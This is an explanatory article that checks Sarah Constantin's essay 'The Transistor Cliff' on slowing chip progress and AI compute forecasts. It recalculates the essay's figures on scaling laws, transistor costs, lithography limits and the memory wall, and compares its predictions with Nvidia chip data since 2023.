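# Sarah Constantin's "The Transistor Cliff": slowing hardware and AI forecasts based on computing power

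## What does the essay argue?

"The Transistor Cliff" is an essay by Sarah Constantin about what happens to AI progress if computer chips stop improving. It appeared in mid-2023 in the third issue of the essay magazine *Asterisk*, which was devoted to AI. Constantin has a doctorate in mathematics from Yale and worked in data science and machine learning at Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics. Constantin also founded LRI, which funds research into longer lifespans, and blogs about the scientific literature in many fields.

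The editors of Asterisk open the issue by observing that, for a decade, models have become more capable as developers used more computing power to train them. If the trend continues, they write, people now alive will see machines that match or exceed human intelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote another article for the issue, summarized the usual reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*: cheaper computing allows bigger training runs, which produce smarter models. Constantin examines the first step in that reasoning. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, and for decades chips followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years. Constantin asks what comes after Moore's law and how much of AI progress depends on it.

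### Why more compute meant better models

In this field, compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Constantin writes "flops" for both, so readers have to work out from context whether it means an amount or a speed.

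A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, one for each connection in the network. (Constantin equates them with the network's nodes, a slip that does no harm to the arithmetic.) Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the resulting rule of thumb:

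compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

The case that compute buys better models rests, in the essay, on a result from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With a model of the best size for the budget and plenty of data, the loss followed a power law:

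L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the compute and C₀ a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Multiply C by ten and the constant drops out:

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.891

Constantin calculates that ten times the compute therefore lowers loss by about 11%, but concedes that it is hard to say what this means in terms of ability. For example, a model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and an 11% cut in loss raises that to about 7%. This is a modest gain for ten times the compute, but the trend was attractive because it was regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end of their range, though they noted that it must flatten eventually, since loss cannot fall below zero.

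Researchers have since amended this law in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly to train bigger models and increasing the data only slowly. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) recounts that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed in 2022. They held that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as compute grows, and that the models of the day were too big for their data. Their rule, named after their model Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

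The exponent has also turned out to be uncertain. The 2020 formula has no floor on the loss, but some loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out of a fit can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same data yield an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. A more flexible fit in that paper gives an exponent of 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, so the familiar 0.05 may be an average of two regimes. If the lower exponent is right for big models, the essay's 11% is somewhat too high.

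Developers have also improved models after the initial training on text prediction, in what they call post-training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In 2023, though, "more compute, lower loss" was a fair summary of how the field had advanced, and Constantin's argument depends only on that.

### Where compute comes from

Constantin breaks the compute of a training run, the single long computation that produces a model, into four factors:

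compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization

The essay calls the second factor "cores", but Constantin uses the word to mean the number of processors working in parallel. These days they are mostly GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can do when it never has to wait. For Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, that is 312 trillion FLOP/s. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice.

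The formula is true by definition, so compute can grow only if at least one of its factors does. Constantin says that the largest training runs already last months and that firms may see no profit in spending years on one model. Utilization is 30% to 75% at best, because chips spend part of their time fetching data from memory and exchanging it with each other, and it drops as a run spreads over more chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs lower, at 30% to 50%. By either estimate, utilization could perhaps double or triple, but no more. The remaining factors are the number of chips and their peak speed. Constantin says that compute will grow as fast as chip numbers and chip speed do, provided that large laboratories are short of time more than of money.

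The essay gives no evidence on laboratories' budgets, so the condition remains an assumption. The claim about time has more support from a rough calculation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 chips, and GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 chips. That is 68 times the compute on 2.5 times the chips. GPT-4's chips were A100s, each about 2.5 times as fast at peak as the V100s used for GPT-3. Faster and more numerous chips therefore explain a factor of about six. The remaining factor of eleven must have come from longer training and better utilization. Constantin considers both sources nearly used up, so a laboratory could not get another jump of the same size the same way. The split is approximate because the GPT-4 figures rest on second-hand reports.

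Constantin cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute of leading models rose by about eight orders of magnitude, or 100 million times, between 2012 and 2023. If the largest models kept growing at "their current pace", their compute would rise by another three orders of magnitude by the end of the decade. That increase would cut the loss by 29% under the 2020 law.

Constantin's baseline already includes a slowdown. Growth of eight orders of magnitude in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is more than a fivefold increase every year, while three orders in the seven years to 2030 is a factor of 2.7 a year. If she had extended the earlier average, she would have projected five orders of magnitude by 2030.

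The essay argues that physical limits will probably stop transistors from shrinking within a decade, and that new chip designs may or may not make up for this. Memory could become the limit sooner, since a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, and in that case compute might not even triple by 2030. Better algorithms could loosen the constraint. Small models, trained cheaply on well-chosen data for particular tasks, could also weaken the incentive to build giant ones. Constantin gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but concludes that the period in which the easiest way to improve a model is to enlarge it may be close to its end. Progress would then have to come from new applications, fine-tuned variants of existing models, and better architectures and algorithms. The result could look like another "AI winter", a period of stalled progress and thin funding, or it could equally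 be an acceleration, driven by "less predictable factors than the steady drumbeat of Moore's Law".

### The error about GPT-2

Constantin compares three generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and, according to the essay, 300 million tokens of training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 to 400 billion tokens. Constantin concludes that GPT-3 took about 200,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, that GPT-4 took 60 to 150 times as much as GPT-3, and that growth "seems to have slowed".

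The essay's figure of 200,000 does not follow from its inputs. GPT-3 had 117 times the parameters and 1,000 to 1,333 times the tokens, so the product is between 117,000 and 156,000. The token count is also far too low, which is a more serious error.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes a training set of slightly over 8 million web documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, but gives no token count. Kaplan and colleagues applied the same tokenizer to an enlarged version of the dataset and got 22.9 billion tokens from 96 gigabytes. At that rate, 40 gigabytes is about 9.5 billion tokens, roughly thirty times the essay's number.

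GPT-2's batch size also suggests that 300 million tokens is too low. The model processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens, before each update of its weights. With 300 million tokens, training would have ended after fewer than 600 updates. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run had 250,000 updates, and the warm-up alone took 3,000.

The number of times GPT-2 went through its data is harder to establish, because Radford and colleagues do not report it. Several passes were normal then, and they do mention that predictions on held-out text were still improving with more training time. Thomas (2026), a programmer who tried to match GPT-2 at home, estimates about 42 passes in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* but calls the numbers shaky. A middle case assumes that GPT-2 trained for as many updates as the standard run of Kaplan and colleagues, who worked at the same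 company a year later and used the same batch size. The table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token and assumes 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, which reproduces Epoch AI's estimate for that model.

| Assumption about GPT-2 | Tokens processed | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute relative to GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's figure | 300 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 117,000 times |
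| One pass through the data | 9.5 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3,700 times |
| As many updates as Kaplan and colleagues' standard run | 131 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 270 times |
| 42 passes, as Thomas estimates | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 90 times |

The true ratio is probably near the bottom of the table, in the low hundreds or just under. Even with a single pass, the essay's figure would be about fifty times too high.

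Constantin's figure for GPT-4 holds up much better. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which is within the essay's range. The 90% interval in Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* runs from about 26 to 142 times.

The corrected figures mostly remove the slowdown between generations that "The Transistor Cliff" describes. In the essay, training compute grows 200,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and around 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The corrected multipliers are perhaps 90 or 270 for the first jump and 68 for the second. The yearly pace did fall, because the second jump took 34 months and the first took 15. But GPT-2 is a poor starting point for measuring growth in the largest models, because it was not one of them. Even on the highest estimate here, it used less than twice the compute of AlphaGo Lee, the Go program that DeepMind had built three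 years earlier, so much of the increase to GPT-3 was OpenAI catching up.

Epoch AI's list provides better evidence. From AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Lee in January 2016, compute grew about 4,000 times, or twelvefold a year. From AlphaGo Lee to GPT-4, it grew about 11,000 times in seven years, or 3.7-fold a year. Choosing other models would change these rates, but is unlikely to account for such a large slowdown. Constantin was therefore right that growth had slowed, although the evidence she used does not show it. Most of the slowdown seems to date from around 2016.

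The correction also changes how "three orders of magnitude by 2030" compares with the steps between earlier GPT models. Constantin presents this increase as larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and smaller than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If GPT-2 went through its data four or more times, the increase is larger than both. Three orders of magnitude is also on the low side as an extrapolation, since seven more years of the 3.7-fold yearly growth seen from 2016 to 2023 would give almost four orders of magnitude.

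## Are transistors reaching a limit?

Peak speed depends more directly on transistors than the other three factors in Constantin's compute formula do. Whether Moore's law had failed by 2023 depends on which of Constantin's two versions one uses. In the first, the number of transistors on the best available chip keeps doubling, and that number was still rising in 2023. In the second, the doubling must happen at the lowest cost per transistor. Constantin says this version ended in 2011 with the 28 nm process node (process nodes are generations of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres).

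People in the industry have talked past each other for the same reason. *Moore on Moore* quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called Moore's law dead in September 2022, and Pat Gelsinger of Intel, who called it "alive and well" the same month. Both could be right if they meant different versions of the law.

Cost was part of Moore's law from the start. In a 1965 passage quoted by Design & Reuse (2014), Gordon Moore wrote that "complexity for minimum component costs" was doubling every year. Constantin credits the two-year doubling to that 1965 paper, but according to APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore’s Law* (2023), Moore didn't adopt that rate until 1975.

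### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. Leaving design costs aside:

cost per transistor = wafer cost per mm² ÷ (transistors per mm² × yield)

Yield is the share of chips that work. A new node makes wafers more expensive but packs transistors closer together, so the cost per transistor falls only if density grows faster than the wafer price and if yield doesn't drop much.

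Several other sources agree with Constantin that 28 nm was the turning point. Design & Reuse called it the last node of Moore's law in 2014. Tim Culpan wrote in a 2022 Bloomberg column, carried by TechCentral, that the price per gate levelled off at 28 nm and then rose. A chart by Google's Milind Shah, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, shows the cost of 100 million transistors flat or rising since the same node. Estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) varied. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, its head, Jones (2015), recalled an IBS projection of higher gate costs at 20 nm and 16/14 nm, but saw a more favourable cost trend at 10 nm. In a later IBS estimate, copied to a hardware forum by witeken in *Handel Jones*, the cost is flat from 28 nm to 7 nm because falling yields cancelled the gain in density.

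Apple's phone chips show a different trend. According to figures from the analyst Ben Bajarin, reported by TechSpot, the 28 nm chip of 2013 had a billion transistors and cost $0.07 per mm², while a recent 3 nm chip has 20 billion and costs $0.25 per mm². Notebookcheck's *TSMC 3nm wafer costs surge to $18,000* says these chips measure between 80 and 125 mm². If both chips measured 100 mm², a billion transistors cost about $7 in 2013 and about $1.25 at 3 nm. This calculation assumes that every chip works, which makes the newer node look cheaper than it is, but yield alone is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold fall.

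Constantin writes that transistor costs have risen to $2.16 at 3 nm, a level last seen around 2005, but gives no source or unit, and the origin of the number remains unknown. It cannot be the price of one transistor, because the silicon in an iPhone would then cost $43 billion. Dollars per billion transistors would be about the right size, but $2.16 would then be far below the 28 nm price above, contradicting the claim that costs have risen. The unit could also be dollars per 100 million logic gates, which are small circuits of about four transistors each. That works out at $5.40 per billion transistors, which is plausible for a large chip.

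AI depends on large chips, which are more likely to contain a defect. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at the 5 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and around $11 at its coming 1.6 nm node, A16. The firm is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact figures. Costs had already levelled off at earlier nodes. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that the same chip would cost $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Patel and Ahmad (2022) calculated that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm would make transistors 15% cheaper at best, and no cheaper in other variants of the 3 nm node.

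Whether a transistor costs more at 2 nm than at 3 nm depends on the wafer price, which TSMC does not publish. IBS expected a 2 nm wafer to cost $30,000, about 50% more than a 3 nm wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. PhoneArena relayed a later report that the increase was only 10% to 20%. Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* puts the gain in density at 15% to 23%. A transistor would therefore cost 22% to 30% more at the IBS price, and between 11% less and 4% more with the smaller increase.

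So the steep decline in cost per transistor probably did end around 28 nm, though small chips kept getting cheaper per transistor, and costs have clearly risen only recently. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights who had defended Moore's law for more than forty years, gave up on the cost version in October 2025. *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) argues that the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than density does. Hutcheson's undated companion note, *Moore's Law broken?*, describes a test Moore proposed in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if cost per area rose by more than 30%. The note also points out that inflation of 4% a year raises prices by 8.2% over two years, so a 7% gain in density would not keep up.

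Hutcheson does not conclude that progress will stop. Chipmakers still shrink transistors, but they do it to make chips more valuable instead of cheaper, and AI customers pay for them. At $5.40 per billion, the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's B200 cost about $1,100, while the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Doubling the cost of the transistors would add a few percent to the price. For AI training, it therefore matters much less that transistors have stopped getting cheaper than it would if they stopped getting smaller.

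### The two physical limits

The voltage on a transistor's gate turns it on or off by lowering or raising an energy barrier that electrons must cross for current to flow. Heat gives electrons random kicks, and the chance that a kick carries one over a barrier of height E is roughly

e^(−E / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors and each has a billion chances a second to go wrong. With a barrier of 60 kT, the chip makes about one error every two weeks. With a barrier of 40 kT, it makes over 400 a second. Smaller transistors switch with less energy, so at some size they become useless quite suddenly.

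Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm and expects the industry to get there by about 2030. That date is doubtful because, according to a footnote in the Asterisk essay, the "3 nm" in a node's name is a marketing term and the gates at that node are 16 to 18 nm long. They would have to shrink by a factor of 3 to 4.5 to reach the limit. At the historical rate of 30% per generation, that takes three to four generations, and generations have become longer. Gwennap noted in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC's 3 nm chips were due three years after its 5 nm chips. Even at the old rate of shrinkage, the early to mid-2030s is a likelier date. Other materials could lower the limit itself. Constantin mentions a transistor from Tsinghua University with a 0.34 nm gate, though making billions of them on a chip is much harder than making one in a laboratory.

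The other limit comes from the light that manufacturers use to print circuits. They shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, and light cannot draw details much smaller than its own wavelength. (Constantin writes "half the frequency" where she means half the wavelength.) The slides of Kloukinas, an engineer at CERN, give the standard formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

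Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ describes the printing process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. *Moore's Law, past and future* recounts that the industry used a wavelength of 193 nm through the 2010s. At that wavelength, the smallest feature is about 36 nm with the best lenses. Extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nm, reduces this to about 10 nm with an NA of 0.33, and to about 6 nm with the 0.55 NA of the newer "high-NA" machines.

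Constantin puts the limit in the "tens of nanometers", which fits the older light better than the new. Manufacturers can also print finer patterns by exposing a layer several times with shifted masks. Each of these methods costs money. According to New Electronics, high-NA machines expose only half the usual area at once, so makers of big chips must stitch two halves together or redesign the chip. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, expected photolithography to reach its limits around 2029. That limit looks more economic than physical, and customers willing to pay can push it back.

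### Three ways round

Constantin's first alternative is to stack transistors on top of each other and to combine several pieces of silicon in one package. She expects this to raise density at least tenfold by 2030 and perhaps tenfold again in the 2030s. She bases this partly on Samsung's prediction that memory chips will have 1,000 layers by 2030. Memory is a weak analogy for processors, because most of it is idle at any moment, while stacked processors would all give off heat at once.

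Stacked logic has advanced slowly, while packaging several chips together has done much better. At a conference in late 2024, TSMC showed a working connection between an upper and a lower transistor on real silicon, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considered the most important result in the area. Intel presented nothing on the subject that year. Kloukinas credits the stacked design with twice the logic density and tentatively suggests that it may be the last new transistor architecture. A tenfold increase in logic density by 2030 looks out of reach, because stacking offers only a factor of two and has not reached the market.

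Constantin next considers special-purpose chips, with a gain of up to ten times. Her example is Google's third-generation TPU, which she says is two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100. Google's own figure is 123 trillion FLOP/s per chip, against 125 trillion for the V100, so the comparison was probably with a board of four TPUs. But she was right that special-purpose chips in general had not clearly overtaken GPUs, partly because Nvidia made its GPUs more specialized by adding units that do little except multiply matrices.

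For optical switches and memristors, Constantin gives a range of five to 1,000 times and warns that they may yield nothing. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. Laboratories have made memristors about 1 nm across, but the technology is unproven. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but they cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they carry. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* reports that this makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, and that start-ups in the field have turned from optical computers to optical links between ordinary chips.

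### The arithmetic of the scenarios

Constantin combines these possibilities into two scenarios. In the one she considers moderately likely, Moore's law holds until 2040 thanks to stacking, and a GPU's peak speed grows from "nearly a teraflop" in 2022 to hundreds of exaflops, "a five-order-of-magnitude increase". In the pessimistic one, speed rises by two orders of magnitude by 2030 and then stops rising.

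The increase of five orders of magnitude must start from a petaflop, which is a thousand teraflops. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, does 0.99 petaFLOP/s, and five orders of magnitude above that is about 100 exaflops. Starting from a teraflop, the same increase would reach only 0.1 exaflops.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Constantin says that GPU speed doubles roughly every two years. Over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, that gives

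2^(7/2) ≈ 11 times

and over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 it gives 2⁹, or 512 times. Yet the essay uses 128 times by 2030, which is 2⁷ and needs a doubling every year. Five orders of magnitude by 2040 needs one every 13 months. The faster rate may come from another figure in the essay, a 90,000-fold rise in 20 years, which is a doubling about every 15 months. Constantin does not reconcile the two.

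The gains Constantin lists don't account for the difference either. In the scenario to 2040, special-purpose designs add nothing and transistors remain the basic switch, so nearly all the improvement has to come from stacking. A tenfold gain by 2030 and another tenfold gain afterwards make a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of 1,000 unexplained.

The mistake makes the essay too optimistic about chips. Constantin asks what it would take for the largest models to use 1,000 times more compute by 2030. If training time and utilization stay the same, developers need ten times as many chips if each chip becomes 100 times faster, and about 90 times as many if each becomes 11 times faster. Her pessimistic scenario thus assumes faster progress up to 2030 than a doubling every two years would give.

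### What has happened since 2023

Two years before Constantin's essay, Veedrac's *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) argued against the idea that transistor progress had already stalled and that AI progress would soon stall with it. Veedrac expected Moore's law to end eventually, but thought that after a long history of false alarms, claims that it was ending needed better evidence than usual.

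Data on transistor density since then provides some of that evidence for the pessimists. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 had only about 35% more transistors per mm² than the densest of 2020, whereas doubling every two years would have given almost six times as many. A full node should double density, but *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* (Chen) shows that TSMC's nodes have fallen short since the step from 7 nm to 5 nm. The comparison between 2020 and late 2025 does make progress look slower because it ends just before a new generation of products. TSMC's 2 nm node has since gone into volume production.

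On-chip memory has shrunk more slowly than logic. Processors keep the data they are about to use in small, fast memory cells next to the arithmetic units. These cells did not shrink between TSMC's 5 nm node and its main 3 nm node. TSMC and Intel both promise about 38 megabits per mm² on their competing 2 nm and 18A nodes, an improvement of just under 20%. As the logic around them shrinks, the cells take up a larger share of each chip.

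The industry roadmap has slipped too. It once scheduled a half-pitch (half the spacing between the finest repeating lines) of 8 nm for 2028, but now schedules it for 2033, with 7 nm a year later. According to the roadmap, part of the delay is because chipmakers have better options, such as advanced packaging and moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which saves area without making anything smaller. Wiring has become the harder part to shrink, according to SemiAnalysis. Kloukinas reports that the Belgian research centre imec expects wire spacing to stop shrinking at about 12 to 16 nm, which is a half-pitch of 6 to 8 nm. By the roadmap's dates, Constantin's "less than a decade" of further shrinking was roughly right, though Gargini's 2029 was a few years early.

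Nvidia's chips still became much faster. The table gives Nvidia's own specifications, excluding the doubled speeds it advertises for matrices that are half zeros. Nvidia gave the figures for Rubin in January 2026.

| Chip | Launch | TSMC node | Transistors | Peak speed at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Peak speed at lowest precision (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54 billion | 0.31 | 0.31 (16 bits) |
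| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 80 billion | 0.99 | 1.98 (8 bits) |
| B200 | 2024 | 5 nm class | 208 billion | 2.25 | 9 (4 bits) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 336 billion | 4 | 35 (4 bits, training) |

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits simplifies the circuits and reduces the data to be moved, so the same area of silicon can do more operations per second, though each is less precise. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, peak speed at 16 bits rose fourfold, which is a doubling every two years. Peak speed at the lowest precision each chip offers rose almost 18-fold, slightly more than the yearly doubling in Constantin's scenarios.

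The step from the A100 to the B200 shows where such gains come from. Peak speed rose 29-fold, and the increase splits into four factors:

29 ≈ 1.9 (density) × 2 (a second die) × 1.9 (design and clock speed) × 4 (precision)

A die is a single piece of silicon. The A100 is one die, nearly as large as a printing machine can expose, and the B200 joins two dies of that size in one package. Each B200 die holds 104 billion transistors, 1.9 times as many as the A100, so smaller transistors contribute a factor of roughly 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the gain, while lower precision accounts for two fifths. The B200 also draws about 1,000 watts, against 400 for the A100. The chip needs the extra power to run so many circuits at once, but power is not a separate multiplier in the gain.

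Veedrac was therefore right that AI chips would keep improving, but the improvement relied less on shrinking transistors than Veedrac expected in 2021. Constantin was right about transistors but underrated the other ways to improve chips, above all lower precision, which the essay never mentions. Lower precision is also the closest of these to running out. Precision has already been halved twice, from 16 bits to 4, and can be halved at most twice more because a number needs at least one bit.

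## Does slow memory cap the size of training runs?

The essay's strictest limit, no more than a tripling of compute by 2030, comes from memory and would hold however fast chips become.

### Why a chip waits

A large model's weights (another name for its parameters) do not fit on the processor. They sit in separate memory chips, usually a kind called DRAM, and the processor has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. Whether it has to wait depends on how many operations it does with each byte it fetches. The usual rule, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply to many kinds of AI chip, is

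achievable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move to and from memory each second. An A100 does 312 trillion FLOP/s and moves about 2 trillion bytes per second, so it must do roughly 150 operations per byte moved to run at full speed.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace the term "memory wall" to William Wulf and Sally McKee, who warned in 1995 that processors were improving faster than DRAM and that the gap would grow exponentially. Gholami and colleagues calculate that the peak speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose only 100-fold.

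### The calculation

Constantin starts from a run that takes six months at 60% utilization. She counts the other 40% of the time, about 2.5 months, as time spent moving data to and from memory, and supposes that developers would never let it more than double. She also says that DRAM bandwidth has grown 30 times in 20 years, or about 1.19 times a year. At that rate it grows by

30^(7/20) ≈ 3.3 times from 2023 to 2030

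30^(17/20) ≈ 18 times from 2023 to 2040

The essay rounds these to 3 and 17 and concludes that compute can grow no faster than this. But the trend in the largest models would increase compute by a factor of 631 by 2030, and Constantin's projection for chip speed alone is a factor of 128. She writes that a world limited by memory "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

The derivation itself has some problems. Constantin leaves out a factor of two. If memory time can double, compute can grow twice as much as bandwidth, which makes the limits 6.6 and 36 times. The growth rate is also doubtful, because the 30-fold growth that Gholami and colleagues report is for the links between chips, not for DRAM. Their DRAM figure would allow compute to grow 5 times by 2030 and 50 times by 2040, before any doubling. And memory doesn't cause all of the idle 40%, since chips also wait for each other, as Constantin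 mentions elsewhere in the essay.

The date of 2040 doesn't quite follow either. At a growth rate of 1.19 times a year, another 68-fold jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take until about 2048, or 2044 if the missing factor of two is included.

### What the limit leaves out

These corrections are small next to the main problem, which is easiest to see by writing out the time a run spends on memory traffic:

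memory time = compute ÷ (operations per byte × number of chips × bandwidth per chip)

Constantin lets only the last factor grow. But every GPU comes with its own memory, so a run on ten times as many chips has ten times the bandwidth. Developers can split the weights among the chips so that each chip fetches only its own share. Constantin considers buying many more chips and says training time would still be the obstacle, but she doesn't explain why the extra chips wouldn't add bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has been growing by a factor of 4.1 each year.

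Operations per byte can grow as well, because a model's weights stay the same while it processes a batch, so one read of the weights can serve many tokens. At 16 bits, each weight occupies two bytes, and it is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. That is one operation per byte for each token in the batch, so reading weights stops limiting an A100's speed at roughly 150 tokens. Training batches hold millions of tokens, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives 4 million for both GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023.

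Constantin argues that more training data means more calls to memory. According to a footnote in Asterisk, this assumes that batch size stays constant, "which it usually does." But the models she compares had different batch sizes. GPT-2's was about half a million tokens, an eighth of GPT-3's.

No single chip processes the whole batch, though, so comparing 150 tokens with 4 million makes the hardware look better than it is. Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 GPUs, arranged as 64 copies of the model with each copy spread over 64 chips. Each copy handled about 65,000 tokens per update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that the chips processed these in slices of 2,048 tokens. A typical multiplication then involved a block of 12,288 × 6,144 weights and took an A100 about 1 millisecond. The chip can move the weights, inputs and outputs,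 about 226 megabytes in total, in 0.11 milliseconds, mostly while it is still calculating, so memory speed did not limit this step.

The figure of 150 tokens is also too low because it counts only the reading of weights. During training, a chip also adds up the corrections to each weight and writes the running totals back to memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph include this traffic and get minimum slices of 401 tokens for A100 systems and 591 for H100 systems. Some steps, such as normalizing the numbers between layers, do little arithmetic on the data they load. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, need larger batches still. If each token uses one eighth of the weights, the batch must be eight times as big for each weight to be used on as many tokens. Falcon's slices were about five times the A100 minimum, a comfortable but not enormous margin.

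Memory is a much tighter limit when a finished model writes text. The model produces one token at a time, and with a single user the chip must read all the weights for each token, so an A100 would run at less than 1% of its peak speed. Serving many users together helps, but the chip must still reread each conversation's stored record of earlier tokens at every step. For a model built like GPT-3, Patel and Singh calculate that this record takes 19 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it would take 618 gigabytes, more than the 350 gigabytes of weights. Some training now involves the same kind of work, because in reinforcement learning a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Constantin's worry about slow memory applies more to that part of training than to the text prediction she had in mind.

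### The essay's qualifications, and memory since 2023

Constantin writes that if memory bottlenecks loosened tenfold or more, compute might again grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030. She gives two examples of software that could help.

One is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others, and the table of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention computes the table in small blocks on the chip, so it never has to move the full table to and from memory. It tripled the training speed of GPT-2, but Constantin warns that attention is only about 20% of the cost of most large runs. At that share, training would be only 25% faster even if attention took no time.

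The other example is to stop storing the same data on many chips. Constantin credits this with an eightfold speedup on a billion-parameter model. Gholami and colleagues instead say it lets the same memory hold models eight times as big. That extra capacity does not by itself make data move faster.

The essay considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips and connects them to the processor with a very wide data path. Constantin thought cost and heat would hold it back. She put the most advanced HBM at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM. Heat makes stored data decay faster, so the memory has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. She suspected stacks of more than 12 layers might be infeasible.

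HBM is expensive. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that a shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. But companies still buy HBM, and according to SemiAnalysis, all the leading chips for generative AI use it.

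Constantin's guess about layers has held up so far on Nvidia's chips. Blackwell Ultra (2025) and Rubin (2026) both use 12-layer stacks, although the current HBM4 standard allows 16. Bandwidth has grown anyway. The table uses Nvidia's specifications, and its last column divides peak speed by bandwidth to give the number of tokens each chip must process at once before loading 16-bit weights no longer slows it down.

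| Chip | Launch | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Peak speed at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 150 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3.35 | 0.99 | 300 |
| B200 | 2024 | 8 | 2.25 | 280 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22 | 4 | 180 |

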